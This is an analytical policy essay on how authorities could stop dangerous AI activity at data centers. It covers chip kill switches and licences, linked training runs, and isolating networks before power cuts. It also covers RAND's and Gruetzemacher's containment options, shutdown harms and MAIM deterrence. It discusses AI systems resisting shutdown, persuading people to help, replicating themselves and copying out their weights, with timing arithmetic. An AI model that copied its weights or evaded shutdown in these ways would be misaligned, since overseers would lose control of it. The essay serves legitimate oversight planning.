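A software update can add location checks to many chips already in use, but not a protected processor or a tamper-resistant clock. A rule for new chips would therefore take time to matter, though perhaps not long. The MIRI researchers cite a forecast that AI computing would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, chips made before the rule would provide only about a tenth of the total two years later. That would still equal all the AI computing in the world when the rule began, which is plenty to run copies of a finished model.

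Tampering is another weakness. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, letting another device impersonate it. They propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in the hardware, and their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. How well this method would work on hundreds of thousands of chips is unknown.

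The threat from tampering depends on who resists the shutdown. A smuggler has the chips, plenty of time and a reason to modify them. An American cloud company would have to modify the chips across a whole campus without any employee reporting it. An AI system acting alone could not physically alter the chips, so it would more likely attack the software or persuade a person to help.

Remote disabling would also create a new target for attackers. A thief with the right key could switch off chips that hospitals and banks rely on, and stopping several campuses at once could disturb the grid. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, quotes Nvidia's slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." and replies that location software would reveal only a chip's approximate region and that chip operators already collect data such as power use and temperature. That is a good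 answer for location checks but not for remote disabling, which is a kill switch by design. Designers could limit the damage by giving each site its own key, though an authority that had to stop every site would then need many keys.

### Who would hold the keys

The chip's designer is one candidate to hold the shutdown key, since it already knows which chips it has made. But a company that sells chips would lose customers by switching them off, and foreign buyers might fear that its government could order it to. In 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about claims that its H20 chip could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, suggested that Chinese leaders may worry about relying on foreign technology that could be cut off in a crisis. A shutdown feature would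 confirm that fear and give buyers another reason to choose Huawei's chips, which an American key holder could not control.

CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by the US government run the servers for location verification, to avoid conflicts of interest. One trusted organisation may not be enough to safeguard a shutdown key, because it could make a mistake or come under pressure. Control of the key could instead be divided among several holders.

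Suppose five parties hold signing keys. If an order to disable the chips needs three signatures, no single government or company can misuse it, but an official must reach three holders in an emergency. With licences, the signatures keep the chips running instead. If each renewal needs four of the five signatures, any two holders can stop the chips by refusing to sign, which makes a shutdown easier both to obtain and to abuse.

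### Would it matter less where a data center is?

If chip licences worked, a site's power supply would matter much less. An off-grid campus with its own gas field would stop on the same schedule as one that depends on a utility. The authorities would not need to know where the chips were, so licences could also stop chips at the many sites missing from Epoch AI's database. Remote disabling would depend more on a site's network connection than on its power supply or distance from a city.

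A government can require these features in chips that its companies design or that operators use on its territory, but it still cannot count on a rival to install them. Inspectors would also need access to the buildings to check for tampering. If many chips in one area stopped at once, grid operators would face the same voltage problem as if someone had opened the breakers.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that the world should build an "Off Switch" before it needs one, including the laws and institutions for a halt as well as the technology. Chip mechanisms could become part of that, but they cannot yet replace controls at the site. A developer that opens an off-grid campus next year will probably fill it with chips that don't need a renewed licence to keep working, and may run them for years. For that campus, regulators would do better to ask for breakers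 that cut off both the grid and the generators, and for staff authorised to use them.

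## Does stopping one site stop the AI system?

Breakers can cut power to every chip on a campus. Whether that also stops an AI system depends on who else has the model weights and enough hardware to run them. The table lists four cases, from easiest to hardest to stop.

| Case | What the authorities must locate | Who must act | Do borders intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run at one campus | The campus and any stored checkpoints | The developer or one site operator | Rarely |
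| Training run over linked campuses | Every campus in the run | The developer or, if it refuses, every site operator | Sometimes |
| Commercial model in many regions | Every place where the model runs, including customers' own copies | The developer; several cloud companies; licensed customers | Usually |
| Copies on unidentified hardware | The hardware itself | Owners whom nobody has identified | Almost certainly |

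### A training run at one campus

A site shutdown works best against a training run that uses a single campus. The chips exchange data constantly, so the run can't continue elsewhere while they are off. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives xAI's Grok 3 as an example of a model trained in one place. The authorities would need to find only one site and, if its operator cooperated, contact only one company.

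Shutting down one campus may not end a training run, because anyone with a recent checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and a second campus of similar size can resume the run there. A checkpoint from late in the run may already be a usable model. A developer may well keep copies off-site in case of a fire, so an order to stop the run should also forbid loading its checkpoints anywhere else.

### A training run over linked campuses

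Companies link campuses because they can't get enough power in one place. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. It connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft manager Alistair Speirs said the network runs "one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*.

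The usual technique for training one model across several campuses is data parallelism. Each campus trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data, and the campuses regularly combine what their copies have learned. In the standard form they do this after every batch of data, so if one campus drops out, the others have to wait until engineers remove it from the run. Newer methods can reduce this communication by a factor of 500, according to Kryś and colleagues. With either method, shutting down one campus reduces the number of chips available but leaves copies of the model at the other campuses.

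Some recent systems can keep training when part of the hardware stops working. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system that divides the chips into separate "islands", so that a failure on one doesn't interrupt the others. A program called the syncer combines the islands' work, and it runs on very stable ordinary processors rather than AI chips. Google DeepMind wanted to limit the damage from breakdowns, but deliberately shutting down one island would probably affect the others just as little.

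*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a test of a related system on three supercomputers. Sites left the run four times. The system had to take back 1.2% of the blocks of training data it had handed out, but it lost none and used none twice. The finished model was clearly worse at predicting unfamiliar text than one trained at a single site, with a perplexity of 34.7 instead of 28.2 (lower is better). The test used one small model, so it is weak evidence about whether a company could train a leading model this way.

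A cooperative developer could use its control software to end a training run linked across several campuses. If the developer refused, the authorities would have to shut down every campus. Stopping only the syncer, which combines the campuses' work, would leave each campus with working chips and a copy of the model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concluded that a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, was technically feasible. Stopping that run without the developer's help could take 23 local shutdowns.

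It is hard to tell how common linked runs are. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google used several data centers to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, two older models, but the companies have not published the distances between the sites, which may have been next to each other. Future runs could cross borders. *ScaleAcross* (2026) gives data sovereignty as one reason to spread training out, since each country's data can stay in that country while the sites exchange only updates to the model. Each government could then stop only the part of the run on its own territory.

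Kryś and colleagues use "decentralised" for training in which many parties contribute chips and no central organisation coordinates them. A fully decentralised run would therefore have no central organisation that could be ordered to shut it down. No project had fully decentralised its training by July 2025, but the startup Prime Intellect had come close with INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters. It was trained on GPUs on different continents that synchronised every 38 minutes. *Agora* (2026) describes a "permissionless" system for training over the internet, which people can join without anyone's approval.

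Slow connections limit decentralized training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* calculated that a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years to train over the internet with basic data parallelism. Better methods have made it practical to train models with billions of parameters this way, but Microsoft's large training jobs involve trillions.

### A commercial model in many regions

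Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centers, as Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes. If one site fails, the provider can send users' requests to the others. According to *Can't we just unplug it?*, software engineers consider a design badly flawed if one failure could bring it down, and they plan for someone pulling out the power supply. Shutting down one site might slow a commercial model for its users, but the model would keep running.

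A better option is for the developer to withdraw the model from all its servers at once. Anthropic, for example, could in principle stop a model at every site it uses, whoever owns the chips. If the developer refused, officials would have to tell each cloud company which machines to stop, and they would probably need the developer's records to identify them. Some of the machines might also be abroad.

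Even a willing developer can't withdraw copies that customers run under licence on hardware they control. The hacking agent in Colgan and colleagues' example was one of these copies. Officials would have to find each customer and the data center it uses.

### Copies on unidentified hardware

A finished model can run on less than a full data center campus. If one copy fits in a standard rack of 72 chips, SpaceXAI's small cluster in a shared Atlanta building would be large enough for about 170 copies. If a developer or a thief publishes the model's weights, anyone can download them, and no government could be sure of finding every copy.

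In November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. They considered agents that obtain their own weights, earn money and pay for computing power to run more copies of themselves. They found no decisive barrier to sufficiently capable agents doing this on a large scale.

Colgan and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models roamed the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But an agent can act on other people's machines while its model still runs on the developer's servers, and in that case the developer can stop it there. This no longer works once the agent has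 copied its weights and found other chips to run them on.

People have stopped widely scattered software before. In 2017, the WannaCry worm, which spread from computer to computer by itself, caused about $1 billion in damage. According to GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, it contained an accidental kill switch that halted the attack after seven hours. This meant nobody had to find every infected computer first. But that was luck, and an AI system that had prepared to survive would probably not have such a switch.

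### Why the network may have to go first

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and a 10-gigabit link carries 10 billion bits a second:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

A site's diesel may last 96 hours, long enough for the same link to send more than 400 copies of the file. During the 90-minute staged shutdown of ten campuses described earlier, the last campus could send six complete copies if its link stayed open.

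Copying a model's weights requires only the storage that holds them and network equipment, not GPUs. If the storage and network equipment have backup power and the GPUs do not, as may be the case at Fairwater Atlanta, a power cut could stop the model from running but leave its weights open to copying.

If there is any risk that the model's weights will be copied to outside systems, the operator should disconnect the site from outside networks first, then stop the servers, and cut the power last. The main drawback is that disconnection also blocks remote commands, including any signed order for the chips to switch off, so staff would have to be in the building to finish the shutdown.

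An operator can also set a limit in advance on how fast model weights can be copied. If it caps outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights at 100 megabits a second, copying one terabyte takes about 22 hours. The cap might inconvenience a developer that often moves models between sites, but it would give people most of a day to notice the transfer.

Isolating a site is simple if its operator agrees, since the operator can switch off its own routers. If the operator is unwilling or has lost control, the authorities have to go to the companies at the other end of each line. These may include several internet carriers, the exchanges where networks meet and the owner of a colocation building. By the arithmetic above, one forgotten 10-gigabit line could be enough to copy the weights out of the site.

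Large technology companies also have private networks. Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in one year, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that dedicated cables will connect its AI data centers to one another. If the public carriers disconnected the Atlanta site, it could still exchange data with the Wisconsin site. A plan to isolate a site therefore needs a full list of its connections, which the site's owner is best placed to provide.

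### Dependence and spread

*Can't we just unplug it?* describes six properties that make an AI system hard to stop. The system may gain power very quickly, hide what it is doing, have no single point of failure, become essential to people, defend itself, or copy itself. It doesn't need all six to be a problem.

The essay predicts that dependence will be the first property to matter. If people rely on a system for work or daily life, stopping it hurts them and gives them a reason to oppose the decision. Emotional attachment to AI companions could have the same effect. The essay also asks who "we" are in "can't we just unplug it", since a government, a developer and a hospital that uses the model may disagree about whether the danger justifies shutting it down.

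Replication is harder to deal with once it has begun. According to the essay, licensing and monitoring of computing power would probably come too late against a system that was already copying itself. That seems right for copies on hardware outside the monitoring scheme, though authorities could still stop any copies on registered chips. Both problems get worse with time, because a system becomes more disruptive to stop as more people use it, and finding every copy becomes harder as the number of copies grows.

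### RAND's three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines what the United States could do if a catastrophically dangerous AI system had spread around the world or was about to. It covers only measures that might have global reach and that the country could take alone and at short notice.

The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon detonated in space can produce a pulse that damages electronics on the ground. The effect on data centers is very uncertain because buildings protect their contents. A windowless building with metal walls, for example, weakens the pulse about tenfold. Vermeer estimates that strong pulses over a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 detonations. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate, and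 the damage to power grids could hurt people more than it hurt the AI system. Vermeer thinks the conditions for success are extremely unlikely to be met. Where authorities can identify specific targets, he suggests they might instead cut power to a group of data centers or a region.

A global internet shutdown would be less violent, but Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to help. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Other methods would need the cooperation of many network companies outside the United States. A partial shutdown could slow the system's spread, but it would also disrupt banking, public safety and industrial control systems. Existing copies of the system would keep running, and people would have to find them without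 the internet.

The last option is to use specialised AI programs against the dangerous system. One type would compete with it for computing power, and another, which Vermeer calls "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete it. These programs would do less physical damage and could use whole data centers legitimately, while the dangerous system might be limited to whatever chips it could get access to. But they are speculative, and a program capable enough to defeat the dangerous system might itself be hard to control.

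Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI system that has already spread worldwide, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore very important. This is an extreme case, and the study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, so it doesn't show that they would fail against a system at a few known sites.

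### Gruetzemacher's classes of containment

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers the options between stopping one site and shutting down much of the world's infrastructure. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from incidents in which an AI system works against people. For accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people can quickly reset. Against a hostile system, officials would escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

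| Class | Scale of the response | Against a hostile system | In an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most about one data center | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches; human approval at set points |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on computing and networks | Shutting down networks and computing clusters | Emergency shutdown orders; separating parts of national networks |
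| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Cutting power and production despite catastrophic harm | Shutdowns coordinated across several countries |

Officials would move up to a stronger class of response when the incident was causing about as much damage as that response would. Gruetzemacher thinks it unlikely that an incident would require closing only two or three data centers, because either closing one would be enough or the system would already have spread so far that the response had to be much larger. This is plausible for a system that copies itself, but less so for a training run across linked campuses, where officials might need to close just two or three sites.

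The framework also requires officials to neutralize the threat before they restore service. If they turned the power and networks back on while a working copy remained, the emergency could start again. Gruetzemacher proposes restarting data centers in a "safe mode" for checks. For a single campus, this would mean having staff inspect the machines and secure the weights before reconnecting the site to outside networks.

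The framework does not cover detection, a gap Gruetzemacher acknowledges. Officials would have to know whether an incident was accidental or hostile to choose the right response, and a hostile system's actions might look accidental at first. The framework would also do little against copies on consumer devices, because its middle class of responses works only on infrastructure that the authorities can reach.

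### Foreign and orbital sites

Gruetzemacher argues that no country could manage a widely distributed incident without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty. The United States can't simply switch off Huawei's site at Horinger. At the planned campus in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI could stop its own software from the United States, but the site's circuit breakers would be under Emirati jurisdiction.

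A government asking another to shut down a site would need to show why. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main needs they identified was to establish who or what was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it.

Some companies have proposed solar-powered data centers in orbit. A government could not cut their power through a utility or pipeline, so it would have to rely on the operator to send a shutdown command, or on the ground stations that connect the satellites to Earth.

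### The case that a few sites matter most

Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities less widely than it might seem. Running a large model for many users takes specialised chips, usually in large clusters, and costs more than most people or organisations can afford. The authorities can shut those clusters down. A copy on a few hidden racks could still be dangerous, but it could not do as much work as the thousands of copies that a large campus can run.

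Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that companies keep building giant data centers even though the power is hard to get, which suggests that spreading training over long distances has real drawbacks. Those drawbacks may be shrinking, since the same article reports that Microsoft had signed more than $10 billion in contracts with fibre companies. For now, the largest campuses remain the best targets for stopping the training of leading models.

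The largest sites matter less for running AI systems than for training them. A few sites hold half of the tracked computing capacity, but the tenfold growth forecast cited in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* implies that the world's capacity doubles about every seven months. At that rate, switching off half of the world's AI chips would undo only about seven months of growth. That could greatly hinder a system that needed to run millions of copies, but an agent breaking into a few hundred organisations might need only a few racks of chips.

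Large sites also matter because a dangerous system is likely to start at one. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable system escapes human control when it still depends on identifiable hardware and has no backup copies. During that period, shutting down the site would also shut down the system. If the system had an open 10-gigabit link and enough chips at the other end, the period could be as short as 13 minutes.

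## Who would be harmed by a shutdown, and does it matter how near they live?

A shutdown can harm the people who depend on a data center's computers and the people who live near the building. These are often different people. If a bank's software stops, its customers lose access to their accounts wherever they live. Only the neighbours breathe the exhaust if diesel generators run all night. Building in a desert would avoid that exposure, but the bank's customers would still lose access to their accounts.

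### Shared buildings and cloud regions

Shutting down a data center does the most harm to those who depend on it when many organisations share its equipment. For example, cutting power to the Atlanta building that houses SpaceXAI's small cluster would stop the other tenants' computers too.

Cloud companies reduce this risk by using several buildings. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has 39 regions around the world, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). Each region has at least three availability zones, which are physically separate groups of data centers within 100 kilometres of one another. A customer that keeps copies of its programs in two zones can keep running them if one zone fails. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing a single data center would matter little to Amazon's operations. Losing several in the same zone could leave too little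 capacity for all the work.

Shutting down one cloud data center might inconvenience almost nobody, or it might take a hospital offline. Much depends on what remote backups each customer has arranged, which TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* says is the customer's own responsibility. An official outside the company would have no quick way to check these arrangements.

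### The Daejeon fire

A fire in South Korea showed how much can depend on one building. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery exploded at the National Information Resources Service, a government data center in Daejeon. The fire destroyed 96 core systems, and officials shut down another 551 as a precaution, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025).

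A data centre fire in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down the country's main portal for public services and the post office's banking and mail systems. Some people could no longer use the mobile identity checks that internet banking requires. Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea restores some services after data centre fire* (2025) lists the customs, police and fire agencies among the organisations affected. The fire also disabled the national system for reporting infectious diseases, whose backup in other regions was not yet fully working. People in Seoul, about 140 kilometres away, lost these services too.

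Recovery took weeks. Staff restarted the undamaged systems in sequence and had 763 of 767 core security devices running again by the second morning, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. The government had restored 46 services after three days. It had restored 260 of 709 after 16 days, according to The Korea Times' *36.7% of online gov't services restored after data center fire* (2025), and 450 after 27 days, according to W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025). Officials had planned on taking up to a month to restore the 96 destroyed systems, with two weeks to obtain equipment and two to rebuild the systems in another city, according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (2025).

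An orderly shutdown destroys no equipment, so it should be much easier to reverse than a fire. Still, 449 services were offline 16 days after the fire, far more than the 96 systems it had destroyed. Some of the delay probably came from damage to the building and from systems that depended on one another. The official count of systems in the building also rose from 647 to 709 in the first two weeks, which suggests that the government did not at first have a full list of them. Anyone planning an emergency shutdown of a shared site would need that list beforehand.

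### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), calls the drone attacks the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centers.

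404 Media reported that the fire department switched off both the power supply and the generators at one of the Emirati sites, and that AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. A local emergency service had shut down the whole site without any special powers over AI. But AWS had no reason to resist, and the danger was obvious, whereas the building might look normal during a loss of control over an AI system.

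*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE region and one in Bahrain. Many customers' backup plans assumed only one zone would fail at a time. The third UAE zone kept working, but some services there had problems because they depended on the damaged zones, according to an AWS status message copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*.

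Digital Today, citing CNBC, named the delivery and taxi platform Careem, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and the banks ADCB and Emirates NBD among the businesses with disruptions. ADCB restored its digital services after about 48 hours but did not give a cause, and The National (2026) could not confirm a link to the AWS fire.

The damage to AWS lasted much longer. On 30 April, its status page still listed 37 disrupted services in the UAE, and the company expected repairs to take several more months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In September, AWS said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE (Arab News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, 2026). Customers who had stored data only in the Bahrain region or in one of the Emirati zones could not get it back. Most customers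 had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

A deliberate shutdown would leave the disks intact, so customers should get their data back eventually. Until then, they might be worse off than many AWS customers were. If officials first disconnected the site from outside networks to protect an AI system's weights, no customer could copy anything out, and only those with a recent backup elsewhere could carry on.

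### Stopping a training campus

A campus that only trains models doesn't serve banks or police forces, so a shutdown mainly costs the owner and the AI developer money. Thomas estimates that a campus earns $10 to 12 billion a year for every 1,000 megawatts, so a 1,000-megawatt campus earns about $27 to 33 million a day. A week-long shutdown over a false alarm would lose roughly $200 million, plus any work done since the last checkpoint. A government could compensate one company for that far more easily than it could compensate everyone whose payment failed or whose ambulance didn't arrive.

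Few of the largest campuses fit this description perfectly, because they also run finished models for paying users. If one stopped, other sites could take over its users' requests only if they had spare chips, and they may not have many. Justin Copie, whose company is an AWS partner, told Haranas that people underestimate how scarce computing capacity for inference is. If there weren't enough spare chips, users might face slower answers or tighter limits for a while.

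A system shutdown would leave no other site to take over. Any doctors or grid engineers who relied on the model would lose it, even if every site running it were in a remote desert. They would need another model or a way to do the work without one.

### Living next to the site

Neighbours have reason to want a shutdown to be complete, with the operator switching off the chips and the generators together, because that stops the exhaust. If the utility disconnects a site and its diesel generators start, the exhaust gets worse. A full shutdown of the gas-powered data center in Sterling, Virginia, would improve the air for its neighbours.

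Distance also protects people from fires. The Daejeon fire started in a battery, and some new AI sites, such as Meta's in Bowling Green, Ohio, will have very large batteries. Fewer people would breathe the smoke from a battery fire in open country, but fire crews might take longer to arrive.

Police, inspectors and specialist engineers would face the same delay. If the nearest qualified team were 200 kilometres away by road, it would need about two hours at motorway speed, which is more than enough time for a model's weights to be sent out over an open network link. Officials could reach a city site within minutes, though they would still have to know which equipment to switch off. In either place, authorised staff already in the building would be able to respond fastest. Remoteness matters most if those staff refuse to act or can't be trusted, because someone else then has to travel there.

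An operator's security could help or hinder a shutdown. Chan reported that AWS protects its sites with guards, fences, cameras and alarms. These would make it harder for anyone to slip in and restart the machines, but the guards could also delay an inspector they weren't expecting. In a thinly populated county, a large campus might have more guards on duty than the sheriff has deputies. The operator and local authorities could prevent many of these problems by agreeing in advance who may enter and by practising the procedure.

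Living near a data center is different from sharing a power line with it. A large campus usually has its own substation, so the utility can disconnect it without cutting off anyone else. A smaller data center in a city may share local lines with homes and shops. In that case, an operator who can switch off only the building would do less harm than a utility that has to switch off the whole line. Rural customers may be few, but if they share a weak part of the grid with a campus, the sudden loss of its load could disturb their voltage more than it would in a city.

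Local politics could help or hinder a shutdown. People who already object to a site's noise or fumes, like the opponents of the gas plants at Project Jupiter and in Southaven, would probably welcome an order to stop. A town that depends on a campus for jobs or tax revenue might press for an early restart. That pressure could be stronger in a small rural county, where one campus might be the largest taxpayer, than in a city with many other businesses. Planning disputes are poor evidence of how residents would react, however, because people might think differently once officials told them the AI system inside was dangerous.

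### The argument for building away from cities

Governments might also prefer remote sites because they expect other countries to attack data centers, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then the head of the AI data company Scale AI.

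The argument starts from the danger that one state might build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone else. That state might develop weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless, and its rivals could not rely on a promise never to use this advantage. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. They would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded.

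Hendrycks and colleagues believe that rivals also have the means to disable an AI project. The largest projects need huge data centers that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and most AI companies have weak security. A rival could start with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike the buildings. Any state that expected this would see little point in racing for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

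MAIM relies on a threat to disable an AI project before it succeeds, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says the main activity to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next.

To keep such a confrontation from turning into a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments put large AI data centers in remote areas. A strike on one would then kill fewer people, and the victim's government would be under less pressure to hit back hard. The superpowers put missile silos far from large cities during the Cold War for a similar reason, so that an attack on the silos would not have to kill city residents. The proposal also includes clear warnings before each escalation, inspections, and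 restraint in protecting AI projects against sabotage. The restraint is meant to keep milder methods effective, so that no rival has to choose between missiles and doing nothing.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* recommends remote sites, separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure, to anyone who prefers this standoff to an American race to superintelligence. A remote campus that shares its power plant with a military base would not count as separate.

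### Would mutual sabotage work?

Several critics doubt that rivals could tell when to act. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that deterrence needs a clear line that a state must cross to reach the goal, and that outsiders can monitor. AI research becomes more automated in small steps, so a state could approach the line without giving its rivals an obvious moment to respond. Some researchers also think that recursive AI self-improvement could move too fast for a rival to notice and react. Inspections would help, but the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade states to accept them, and that threat is weak until inspections exist. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

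Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to disrupt it. They also think a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is limited because everyone can see when a power grid has gone down, while an automated research project could look like ordinary work from outside.

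Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would stop a project, because developers can go back to an earlier checkpoint and an attack is unlikely to reach all the chips. In the crisis simulations Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never halted it. To deter a state that believes its survival is at stake, a rival might have to threaten much more than that state's data centers, which would raise the risk of war. Researchers at RAND led by Iskander Rehman, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state is about as badly off if it gives up a project as if it loses the project to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope.

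Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it only slows a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection, and it would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the benefit smaller, because the plan would then provide time and information without reliably preventing superintelligence.

The Gulf strikes support both sides a little. They put cloud sites out of action for more than six months, which shows that attacks on data centers can do lasting damage, but most customers moved their work to other regions. A giant training run is harder to move than a bank's software, but companies are already learning to spread training over several campuses. If they succeed, a rival would have to attack more places to have the same effect.

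Other objections concern escalation. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers anyway, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce them. They consider a bid for total dominance the real aggression.

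In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether any state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China seemed to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into a very large one.

Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument. Delaney gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down in response. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The inputs are personal judgements, but on these numbers a government that moved its data centers only for this reason would be preparing for something that probably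 won't happen.

Some researchers prefer other ways to keep the peace. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience instead of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled forces an adversary develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

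Building data centers in remote places can reduce the deaths from an attack even if the theory behind MAIM is wrong. But a government can more easily order an attack that would kill few people. Hendrycks and colleagues would see this as partly an advantage, because it makes the threat more believable. If their critics are right that governments will misjudge one another's progress, remote sites could make mistaken attacks more likely as well as less deadly.

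### When a data center is a lawful target

In an armed conflict, a data center's legal status depends mainly on what it does. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains the test in the law of armed conflict. An object is a military objective only if both of these are true:

- It makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
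- Destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Everything else is civilian, and nobody may deliberately attack it. A data center that stores military intelligence or runs AI for planning operations would normally pass the first part of the test. The building itself has to serve the military now or be expected to, so it isn't enough that its owner has a contract with an army or that the site once trained a model that soldiers use today.

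An attacker who doubts whether a site is civilian must presume that it is. Iranian state television said Iran had struck the AWS sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military activity. The law requires an attacker to establish that role before attacking.

Many data centers serve military and civilian customers at once. Under the prevailing view, the whole building becomes a military objective if its military use satisfies both parts of the test. The attacker must still take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and that harm must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If the attacker can't hit the military part separately, the United States and Israel leave damage to the building's civilian parts out of that comparison, while the International Committee of the Red Cross includes it.

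Under either approach, the law gives little weight to many of the harms people suffer when they lose services they depend on. An attacker need not count mere trouble reaching bank accounts, but would have to count foreseeable injury or death, for example because a hospital lost a critical medical service. Such harm is hard to foresee, however, because few outsiders know which services run in a particular data center.

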